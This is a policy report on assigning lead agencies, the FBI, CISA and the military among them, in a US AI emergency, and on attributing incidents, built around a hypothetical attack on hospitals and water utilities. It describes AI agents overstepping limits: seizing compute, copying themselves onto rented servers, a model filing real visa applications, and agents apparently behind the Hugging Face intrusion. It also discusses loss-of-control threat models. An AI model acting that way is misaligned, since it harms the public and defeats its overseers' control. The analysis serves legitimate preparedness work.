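# Civil and military leadership when an AI emergency affects national security

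## AI emergencies and the bodies that respond to them

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm faster than ordinary administration can handle. The government must decide which body will lead the response, choosing among the civil agencies that handle disasters and computer failures, the police, the armed forces and the intelligence services. The cause of an emergency usually determines who leads, so emergency managers deal with floods and air forces deal with missiles. With AI, harm may spread before anybody knows whether a hostile state, a software fault or the AI system itself is behind it, in which case the government has to choose a leader without knowing the cause.

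The body responding to an AI emergency may have very little time. An industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, while an AI malfunction or a coordinated misuse of AI could spread across connected networks in minutes, according to *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Governments differ in how far they have prepared. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes. Australia assigns a leader for each hazard, but Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that AI incidents do not fit neatly under any hazard listed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticises the UK's risk register for treating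 AI as a chronic risk rather than a sudden one. In the United States, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) asked the federal government to clarify which department would be responsible for what. Its three main scenarios (an AI system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a model, and a model helping people make biological weapons) all tell the reader the cause, so they leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is identifying it.

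Suppose that AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) begin to disable systems at hospitals in one US state and at water utilities in another. The hospitals lose their patient records. The utilities lose remote control of their pumps and send staff out to run them by hand. The agents run on servers rented in two countries under false names. No government or criminal group claims responsibility for the agents, and no company reports having lost control of them.

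### Three possible origins

The agents could be part of a hostile attack, in which a state, a criminal group or a single person intends the harm. This includes cases where a person gives an AI system only a goal and the system works out every step. For example, a foreign intelligence service may have told the agents to disrupt American hospitals and let them choose which ones.

The cause could instead be an accident. A security company might have built the agents to attack a practice network and then given them the wrong list of addresses. The agents would then have roughly followed their instructions.

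Autonomous misbehaviour is harmful action by an AI system that no person directed. It differs from an accident because the system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. Researchers call such a system misaligned. For example, a company might ask its agents to finish a long calculation, and the agents might break into other organisations' computers to get more processing power, disabling utilities' systems in the process. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they expect to continue even if somebody solves misalignment.

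The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI risks differently, into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts both unreliable systems and systems that escape control under malfunctions. This grouping suits a survey of risks but is too coarse for choosing a response, because accidents and deliberate resistance by an AI system call for different measures. For accidents, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs built in advance and quick to reset, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For an AI system that works to undermine human control, it recommends a planned series of increasingly severe measures, each with its own authorisation, because such a system adapts to whatever the responders do. The scheme doesn't cover detection or verification,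 so it guides responders only once they know which situation they are in.

Real events may also have more than one origin. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish intent (whether some actor aims at the outcome) from autonomy (whether a human approves the decisive action or the system takes it alone). An operation can therefore be both fully autonomous and fully intended. An attacker can also launch AI agents and then lose control of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a US crisis simulation of this kind of mixed event. Participants first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and later saw signs of foreign interference.

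### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher uses the same definition, which does not specify a cause. Bengio and colleagues consider misalignment the more common concern, but allow that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes scenarios that range from accidental to intentional. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents with autonomous agents, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

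Some official definitions of loss of control have a much lower threshold. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require that recovery be hard. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition in the literature and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that cause too little economic damage to count as national-level emergencies by a US government measure. "Bounded" loss of control does great harm, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

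The difference matters in the hospital and water case. If the cloud companies can switch off the rented servers within an hour, the event is not loss of control under the narrow definition, though it might be under the European one. The hospitals are without records whichever definition is used. If new copies of the agents appear on other servers as fast as the companies close the old ones, the narrow definition starts to fit. Responders probably could not tell on the first morning which situation they faced. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

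### Four kinds of responder

Emergency management and civil cyber agencies keep people safe and services running. In the United States, the main federal agencies are the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Both belong to the Department of Homeland Security, whose secretary answers to the president, while each state has emergency managers who answer to its governor. A governor can generally order an evacuation. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to secure their networks, but it relies mostly on advice and persuasion with private companies. For example, it could send specialists to hospitals, but it could not simply order a cloud company to shut down a customer's servers.

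Police try to find out who committed a crime and bring them to court. City and state police answer to local and state officials, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) answers to the attorney general. With a judge's approval, police can search premises, seize equipment, demand records from companies and arrest people. These powers depend on suspicion of a crime, so they weaken if the emergency turns out to be the result of an honest mistake. They also stop at the border, so the FBI would need foreign police to seize a server abroad.

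The armed forces defend the country against outside enemies. They also have large reserves of people, transport and equipment, and a cyber command that defends military networks and conducts operations on networks belonging to others. Federal forces answer to the president through the secretary of defense. The National Guard normally answers to a state governor until the president calls it into federal service, so troops in the same town may be under two separate chains of command. Military orders bind soldiers, so a general who leads the response ordinarily cannot give orders to a hospital director. The law also generally keeps federal troops out of civilian policing.

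Intelligence agencies find out what foreign states and groups are doing and warn the government. They answer to the president, and several, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Department of Defense. The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency. Intelligence agencies may know better than anyone whether a foreign government rented the servers. Within the United States, they can obtain data from communications companies under legal supervision but have little other power to give orders, and strict rules limit what they may collect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Homeland Defense* (2018), a manual of US military doctrine, warns that oversight rules for military intelligence cover information about Americans even when it is publicly available.

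The cloud companies, rather than any of the four, could stop the agents most directly. Mengesha and colleagues use a similar scenario, in which a model copies itself onto rented cloud servers, to show what a government should settle beforehand: who would detect the problem, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to force a shutdown.

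### Leading, supporting and holding the only tool

The lead agency directs or coordinates the government's response, though governments sometimes divide these roles. In an Australian cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates, according to Open Forum. A supporting body contributes people, equipment or information toward the lead agency's aims and usually keeps command of its own staff.

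Being the only body able to do a necessary task is different from leading the response, but people often confuse the two. If a military helicopter crew is the only one able to reach a family on a flooded roof, the crew does not take over the flood response. The mistake is easier to make in an AI emergency, because the task may be secret and technical. Cyber Command might be the only body able to disable a server whose owner abroad refuses to cooperate, which is a good reason to involve it in decisions but not to put it in charge.

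Being indispensable to the response is a weak reason to put an organisation in charge, since others will be just as indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues rated government capabilities, such as containing a deployed system or mobilising institutions, against a set of invented scenarios, and asked whether the response would fail without each one. In some loss of control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. These results are tentative because the team made the ratings itself, covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, and rated each at most twice. But if the pattern is even roughly right, several organisations will each hold something the response cannot do without, and they cannot all lead. They will need to coordinate, and *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) observes that there was little coordination among the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents.

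Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each class of crisis. This takes little effort and is probably sensible, but a government would still need somebody to lead until it knew which class a crisis belonged to. On the first morning, the hospital and water case could belong to either of two of their classes, "loss of control" or "AI × cyber".

### Homeland defence and support to civil authorities

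An AI emergency can threaten national security without becoming a military matter. HSToday's *Integrating Homeland Security and Homeland Defense Options for the Department of War* quotes a 1988 US executive order that defines a "national security emergency" to include natural disasters and a "technological emergency" as well as military attack. The Department of Homeland Security, a civil department, is the lead agency for carrying out that order.

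The US armed forces have two missions at home. The first is homeland defence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as protecting the country's territory, people, sovereignty and vital infrastructure from attacks and dangers from abroad, and from any other threat the president tells the military to meet. The Department of Defense leads this mission, and civil departments support it. In the second, Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA), the military helps a civil agency, which keeps the lead. The Lightning Press' *Homeland Security*, a commercial digest of US doctrine, explains that a civil authority has to formally request this help, and the president or the secretary of defense then approves it. The president can also order such help directly, according to GAO's *Homeland Defense* (2012), a report by the audit office of Congress.

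The boundary is hard to apply to software. In a 2018 manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define an external threat as "an action, incident, or circumstance that originates from outside of the homeland". Read literally, this doesn't require hostile intent, so a malfunctioning AI agent on a foreign server would qualify. The manual was presumably not written with such agents in mind, however, and a lawyer might well reject that reading. The manual also counts threats that develop inside the country but are caused by outside actors, so an operation that a foreign intelligence service ran from rented servers in Ohio would qualify too. Other passages point toward civil agencies. The manual lists safeguarding cyberspace among the missions of the Department of Homeland Security, and the military steps in, through either of its missions, when a threat exceeds civil capabilities or requires military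 authorities. A shortage of civil capability therefore brings in the armed forces but doesn't determine whether they lead.

*Who's in Charge?*, an article on how US officials developed these concepts, argues that the choice of lead agency determines the military's role, whatever the threat or scenario. On this account, a response is called "homeland defence" because the military has been put in charge, so the label cannot be the reason for putting it in charge.

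The two missions can also run at the same time, and one can turn into the other. In the hospital and water case, military specialists might start by restoring pump controls at the request of a civil agency. If the president then decided that a foreign state was behind the agents and ordered a homeland defence mission, the same specialists might continue the same work, but the Department of Defense would set the priorities for that mission and the civil agency would support the department.

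## How the United States assigns the lead

The United States has no published rule that names a lead agency specifically for AI emergencies. The closest fit is *Presidential Policy Directive 41* (2016), which President Barack Obama issued to organise the federal response to cyber incidents. It divides the response into tasks and gives each task its own lead agency, rather than putting one agency in charge, so work can start before anybody knows the cause. The directive binds federal agencies but is not a statute, and a president can replace it or assign the lead differently in a particular emergency.

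### What counts as a cyber incident

Directive 41 defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. The definition does not require malice. This omission was probably deliberate, because the directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks. The hospital and water case would qualify whether it began as an attack, an accident or autonomous misbehaviour.

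Some AI emergencies would fall outside the definition of a cyber incident. A model that helps somebody make a pathogen can cause enormous harm without endangering a network. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a much smaller event from 2026. During testing, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department said the model never compromised its systems, so the episode may not have been a cyber incident either.

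Directive 41 names lead agencies only for "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Several related incidents can qualify together. That matters in the hospital and water case because officials in each state might see only a local failure until somebody connects the two.

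Federal agencies also rate incidents on a common scale from 0 (inconsequential) to 5 (emergency). An incident counts as significant from level 3, where demonstrable harm is likely. Level 5 means an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. The hospital and water case would probably start at level 3 or 4, and could reach 5 if patients began to die. The rating depends mainly on harm, although the agencies' chart also has a column for "intended consequence", which responders could not fill in for an accident. A higher rating brings more senior attention but doesn't change who leads.

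### Three tasks and three lead agencies

The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads threat response, which means investigating the incident and disrupting whoever is behind it. Attribution is part of this task, so the FBI starts work without waiting for a finding about the cause. The White House justified this choice of lead by noting that significant incidents often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The arrangement suits an AI emergency well because it requires only that possibility.

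The Department of Homeland Security, today through CISA, leads asset response, which means helping victims protect and restore their systems and warning others who may be at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which includes building a shared understanding of the threat and identifying what the government doesn't know.

Each victim continues to run its own organisation. A federal agency manages the effects on its own operations, and the government typically leaves a private company to do the same. A private hospital, for example, would decide whether to cancel surgery, and CISA would help it recover its records.

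This division works well when the cause is unknown, but it was plainly designed for human adversaries. Threat response includes pursuing and disrupting a threat, and the FBI could stretch that to cover an AI system that nobody directs. Directive 41 does not mention studying how such a system behaves or predicting what it will do next, so an agency would have to do that work under a task designed for something else.

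### The coordination group and the armed forces

For a significant incident, the lead agencies meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Senior White House committees can order a group to form, and any two agencies that normally take part in cyber policy meetings can request one. A group must also form when a significant incident hits infrastructure that Homeland Security has identified as likely to cause a regional or national catastrophe if it fails. State governments, companies and foreign partners can join as needed.

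The group coordinates the agencies, but they keep control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. If the members disagree, they can take the question to a White House policy committee called the Cyber Response Group, and from there to the National Security Council, which the president chairs.

The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gives the armed forces a narrow role. The secretary of defense manages the response on the Defense Department's own network, and the department looks after companies in the defence industry. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Agency usually sit on the Cyber Response Group. In other incidents, the military can join a coordination group if needed, and civil agencies can ask for its help through separate procedures. Directive 41 leaves every agency's existing legal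 powers unchanged, so it neither authorises nor prevents operations by Cyber Command abroad.

### The response plan and the offices behind it

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan explains how to carry out Directive 41. The first version, from 2016, described the capabilities agencies would need for each task. The draft update of December 2024 kept the tasks and lead agencies but divided the work into two phases, detection and response, and set out the main decisions in each. It also covered companies and state governments at greater length.

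Public comment on CISA's draft update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan closed on 14 February 2025, according to the agency's web page *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. Six months later the page still offered the update only as a draft. It is unclear whether CISA has finished it since, so responders may still be working from a plan written before CISA existed.

Some of the offices named in 2016 have changed or shrunk. Congress created CISA in 2018, and CISA absorbed the Homeland Security centre that was to lead asset response. The FBI still has its role. The intelligence director was to lead intelligence support through the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, whose position is less certain. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to fold the centre's work into other parts of her office.

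CISA is short of staff. It had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than in January 2025, according to figures from a congressional hearing in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. That is about a third of its workforce. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that the agency has also reduced its help to infrastructure operators. An acting director was still running CISA when the Senate scheduled a hearing for a nominee on 19 November.

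The White House now wants to rebuild CISA, which has added more than 200 people to critical roles and expects to hire over 400 more in the coming months. New staff may take a while to arrive, since about 250 prospective hires were waiting for security clearances in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In the meantime, CISA officially leads asset response but might not have enough specialists to send to several hospitals and water utilities at once. A shortage would make it more tempting to ask for military help, and perhaps military leadership too.

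### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials and outside advisers. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office.

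Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI, in a post quoted in Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, describes a charter that is more relevant to emergencies. The task force is to review AI risks and the existing ways of reporting breaches and other incidents, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

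The task force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. But *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would move the deadline to 12 February. The administration could also extend the work or hand it to a permanent agency, according to the Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

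None of this gives the task force operational command. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story, describes it as "a group of advisers". Published accounts of its charter mention no power to direct an FBI investigation, send troops or order a company to shut down a model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a member, can give military orders, but that power comes from his own office.

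The task force has nonetheless behaved more assertively than most advisory panels. After the visa episode, it said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton went further in an interview on 17 October, summarised by MeriTalk (2026). He said the government had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems, and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. He also said "If your product does that, you are responsible", rejecting the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer.

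It is unclear what legal power, if any, backs these demands. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, and the administration had not announced mandatory reporting by mid-November, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. In an emergency, a company that gets a call from the director of national intelligence may well mistake his advice for an order.

Michael is designing the system through which AI companies would warn the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. This doesn't make the Pentagon the lead agency for those incidents, but if the warnings go there first, military officials could be the first to decide what sort of event the government is facing. On 12 November the task force also discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they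 share such information was due to lapse in early December.

CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary advice for AI developers on 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies defined a new kind of event, an "SI control incident", in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break their operator's controls. If an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions count as instructed. The distinction is useful in an investigation, but responders would need to know the cause to apply it, so Directive 41's older definition works better at the start of an emergency.

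### Critics in Congress and a second task force

CISA helped write that advice, but the administration has left the agency out of public discussion of the Super Intelligence Force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. This worry seems fair, since CISA is the agency that is supposed to know those operators.

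Some Democrats in Congress want to give CISA a larger role. Representatives Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson reintroduced a bill on 8 October to create an AI security task force inside the agency, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The task force would assess AI security work, identify staff shortages and brief Congress twice a year, but it wouldn't command emergency responses. CISA would have a year to set it up. Senator Mark Warner has criticised staff cuts at CISA, and Representative James Walkinshaw has warned that the people who left will be hard to win back after officials publicly attacked the agency.

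The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it set up in a memorandum of 13 October and announced on 5 November. It includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review (2026), the group organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from interfering with each other, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the department's main contact with Clayton's task force. The memorandum covers misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and people or companies that break the law. It does not list autonomous misbehaviour by AI systems, though prosecutors could still investigate the company behind a misbehaving system.

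The group can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation. Prosecutors do not appear to need its approval, but according to National Law Review, the extra step will probably slow them down. Such a delay would be more serious while AI agents were spreading than in an ordinary fraud case.

The arrangements may soon change again. On 25 November the White House said it would move its cyber policy and operations teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. It did not explain how this would affect the committees that settle disputes under Directive 41.

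### The hospital and water case under these rules

The case qualifies as a significant cyber incident because it threatens public health, so the FBI and CISA could request a coordination group on the first morning. The work would divide roughly as follows.

| Task | Who leads | Likely first steps |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Connect the events in the two states and trace who rented the servers |
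| Asset response | CISA | Help restore patient records and pump controls |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Gather what is known about foreign involvement |
| Advice on each sector | Department of Health and Human Services for hospitals, Environmental Protection Agency for water | Judge the effects on patients and water supplies |
| Daily operations | Hospitals and utilities | Move patients and run pumps by hand |

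The first dispute would probably be over the rented servers. The FBI might want the cloud companies to leave them running for a few hours so investigators could see who was sending the agents instructions. CISA might want them shut down at once to protect other hospitals. Both agencies have a claim, since threat response includes acting against "the immediate threat" and asset response includes reducing the incident's effects. Directive 41 requires agencies to balance investigation, public safety and recovery, but doesn't rank them. The White House could settle the dispute, but the agents might reach more hospitals first.

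Physical damage would bring in another lead agency. If towns ran short of water, FEMA or another agency might already be managing the shortage under the separate national plan for disasters. The annex requires the cyber group to form a combined group with that agency, but does not settle which of them decides whether the specialists go first to a hospital or a pumping station.

The Defense Department could also claim part of the response. If one of the hospitals belonged to the armed forces and kept its records on the department's network, the secretary of defense would manage the response there, while CISA and the FBI dealt with the same agents at a nearby civilian hospital. A homeland defence mission would give the department a much larger share, but Directive 41 has no procedure for transferring the lead when the cause becomes clear.

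As director of national intelligence, Clayton would lead intelligence support for the coordination group. As chair of the Super Intelligence Force, he might also call the AI company whose model the agents were using and press it to act. No agency represents AI companies the way the Environmental Protection Agency represents water utilities. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 proposal to give CISA that job. Until an agency has it, Clayton could ask the company to cut off the agents while the FBI asks it to keep them running.

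## Telling an attack from an accident or an AI system acting on its own

Attribution means determining who or what caused an incident, and on whose behalf. In an ordinary cyber investigation, officials look for the intruder, but in an AI emergency they also have to determine whether anyone intended the harm. Finding the answer may take weeks, and a wrong one could lead a government to retaliate against a state that did nothing.

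### How investigators attribute a cyberattack

Investigators rarely find one decisive clue. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as gradually reducing uncertainty on three levels. The technical level covers how the intruders got in, the operational level covers how they organised the operation and what sort of group they are, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Investigators move back and forth between the levels and may start at the strategic level, for example when an intelligence service suspects an operation before any computer shows signs of it.

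For an AI emergency, it helps to split these levels into four questions: what traces the incident left, who or what operated the tools, who sponsored the operator, and what the sponsor intended.

Technical traces often reflect human habits, but clues such as working hours and slang are easy to fake. When the United States indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014, prosecutors noted that the officers' servers checked for instructions only during working hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. Researchers suspected that Spanish speakers had written a spying program called Careto because its code contained Spanish slang, although its servers were in countries such as Malaysia and Austria.

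Investigators sometimes identify the organisation behind an attack by first identifying one person. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to link the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, which had a folder named "office", and used the pictures to locate the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

Identifying the sponsor and the intent usually requires a wider range of sources. In 1998 investigators discovered that spies had been stealing data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. The case overwhelmed the FBI at first. The Defense Department joined the investigation in a supporting role in early 1999 and added intelligence the FBI lacked: intercepted communications, human sources and overhead pictures of suspect buildings. Together they attributed the campaign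 to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next. The intruders' code may show exactly how they got in, but rarely why. Investigators fill the gap with judgement, which can be biased. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials discovering that local Shia activists attacked the national oil company, and assuming without enough evidence that Iran had ordered it. Investigators would face similar temptations in an AI emergency. An intelligence agency that watches foreign states may suspect that one is directing the agents, while a software company may suspect a bug.

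### What changes when the operator is an AI agent

Agents still leave technical traces when they use servers, send traffic and exploit flaws, so responders can find and block them much as they would a human intruder. But agents lack many of the habits that identify people. An agent runs without breaking for lunch or weekends, writes in whatever language suits the task, and can produce new code for each target.

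Recognising the software may not help much either in identifying who is using it, because many groups can share the same tool. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that in November 2026 the FBI warned that both criminals and state-aligned hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source platform for running AI agents.

The hardest question is who operated the tools. There may be no human operator who left personal traces, such as a photo album, for investigators to find. They might find the customer account that started the agents, but its holder could have given them a harmless task, or a thief could have been using the account. Investigators have to establish who started the agents, what that person asked for, and what the agents then did without being asked.

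The possibility that an AI system acted on its own complicates the search for a sponsor. If no person directed the harm, investigators have no chain of command to trace, but the evidence can still suggest one. For example, an AI agent trying to get more computing power might rent servers abroad under a false name, just as a foreign intelligence service would.

Investigators usually infer intent from the target, since stolen card numbers suggest criminals and stolen political documents suggest spies. This method is less reliable with an AI agent, which might disable a hospital simply because the hospital's computers were easy to reach.

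AI agents can also leave better evidence than human spies do. A developer or cloud company may have a record of the instructions the agents received and the steps they took, sometimes with the agents' written reasoning. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but the instructions can show whether somebody asked for the harm. But if attackers run a freely available model on their own machines, no developer has a log of what it did.

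### Why a developer's logs can matter more than network traffic

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference these records could make. Suppose that on the first morning of the hospital and water case, officials put the probability of an accident at 50%, autonomous misbehaviour at 30% and a hostile attack at 20%.

They then learn that the agents' traffic comes from foreign servers. Suppose they would expect such traffic in 60% of attacks, 5% of accidents and 40% of cases of autonomous misbehaviour. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, says to multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood and divide by the total:

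- attack: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- accident: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
- autonomous misbehaviour: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The total is 0.265, so the probabilities are about 45% for an attack, 45% for autonomous misbehaviour and 9% for an accident. The traffic makes an accident unlikely but does little to distinguish between the other two explanations.

Next, an AI developer searches its logs and finds that its own agents were disabling the hospitals' systems, though nobody had instructed them to access those systems. Suppose officials would expect to find such evidence in 80% of cases where an AI system acted on its own, but in only 2% of attacks and 2% of accidents.

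| Cause | At the start | After the foreign traffic | After the log match as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile attack | 20% | 45% | 2% |
| Accident | 50% | 9% | Under 1% |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | 30% | 45% | 97% |

The log match is strong evidence because it is 40 times as likely under autonomous misbehaviour as under an attack. On its own, it would have raised the probability of autonomous misbehaviour from 30% to about 94%. Foreign traffic is much weaker evidence, since it is only one and a half times as likely under an attack as under autonomous misbehaviour.

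The result depends heavily on what the logs contain. If they show only that the developer's model was involved, and not who instructed it, a hostile or careless customer could easily have left the same record. Officials might then put the chance of seeing that record at 50% if the cause was an attack, and the same if it was an accident. The probability of autonomous misbehaviour would then reach only about 57%, with attack at 36%.

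With the original numbers, a search that finds nothing would raise the probability of an attack to about 71%. Relying on that figure would be dangerous if the agents came from a developer that nobody had asked. The calculation also treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once the cause is known, and real evidence often isn't.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack that had taken place on 11–13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. Hugging Face could establish that there had been an intrusion, but OpenAI, the agents' developer, identified its probable source.

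Between 16 and 20 July, outsiders knew about an attack but not about OpenAI's finding. If a government had assumed that foreign hackers were responsible and put its armed forces in charge on 17 July, it would have had to reconsider within three days.

Notice can also come much later. Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, was accessed on 18 June 2026, but the government did not receive notice until 10 September. During those 84 days, no notice prompted officials to preserve evidence or ask a developer to search its logs. Quiet incidents are particularly easy to miss because, as Rid and Buchanan observe, organisations often do not investigate intrusions that cause no obvious damage.

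### The US outages of November 2026

Several large American computer systems failed between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November 2026. The public evidence suggests the failures were accidents, but officials had to reassure a worried country before they knew the causes. The main failures appear below, with dates from a running list by Protos (2026).

| Date | What failed | First explanations |
|---|---|---|
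| 12 November | Microsoft's email and Teams services | A hidden software defect that overwhelmed servers |
| 13 November | The air traffic control network | A newly installed router that flooded the network |
| 16 November | Banking services at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | A problem during routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and other services | An unspecified internal update |

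The most disruptive failure was at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional centres. At that point the agency knew only that its network was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if the network failed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy decided to stop departures across the country.

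Aircraft already in the air landed safely. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris, the contractor that operates the network, stabilised the system by blocking traffic from two sites in Arkansas and Texas. Meanwhile, the White House held an emergency meeting to assess the threat, and agencies checked for a cyberattack, as HeadTopics' *FAA Ground Stop Traced to L3Harris Router Failure* (2026) reports. Stopping flights and isolating the two sites would have made sense whether the traffic came from a bad router, a hacker or an AI agent.

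Published figures for the disruption differ, mainly because they count different things. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November, while Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* also gives the tracking service FlightAware's count of 9,132. That is close to the FAA's count of 9,082 for major airlines alone. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* reports more than 18,000 cancellations over three days. The FAA cautioned that the ground stop did not cause all the cancellations on the first day.

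Reports also disagree on whether the stop lasted four hours or nearly five. The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m., but the FAA ordered the stop at 3:54 and lifted it at 8:15, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026).

### Who had the router logs

Finding the cause of the FAA failure took much longer than containing it. Two days afterwards, Duffy said there was no indication of a cyberattack, but investigators had not found the root cause. Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that on 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee that a technician had forced through a bad installation on a faulty fibre-optic line. On 2 December Duffy told senators that the contractor had misconfigured the router. WPXI's *Duffy says better oversight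 of contractors needed* notes the difference between the last two accounts. All three accounts describe an accident, but they assign blame differently.

Duffy also accused L3Harris of withholding its records, telling the senators, "I can't get the logs because they own it." The company said it had given the FAA full access and that officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. Bedford said the FAA had not been able to interview the technician. Duffy then asked his department's inspector general to investigate. In a memo quoted by ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), he cited "potential misrepresentations" by the contractor.

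Almost three weeks after the failure, a cabinet secretary and his own contractor were still arguing about access to the main evidence. The government would probably have less leverage over an AI developer that had no contract with it, and the developer might have more to lose by opening its logs. Governments would be wise to settle access to such records before an emergency.

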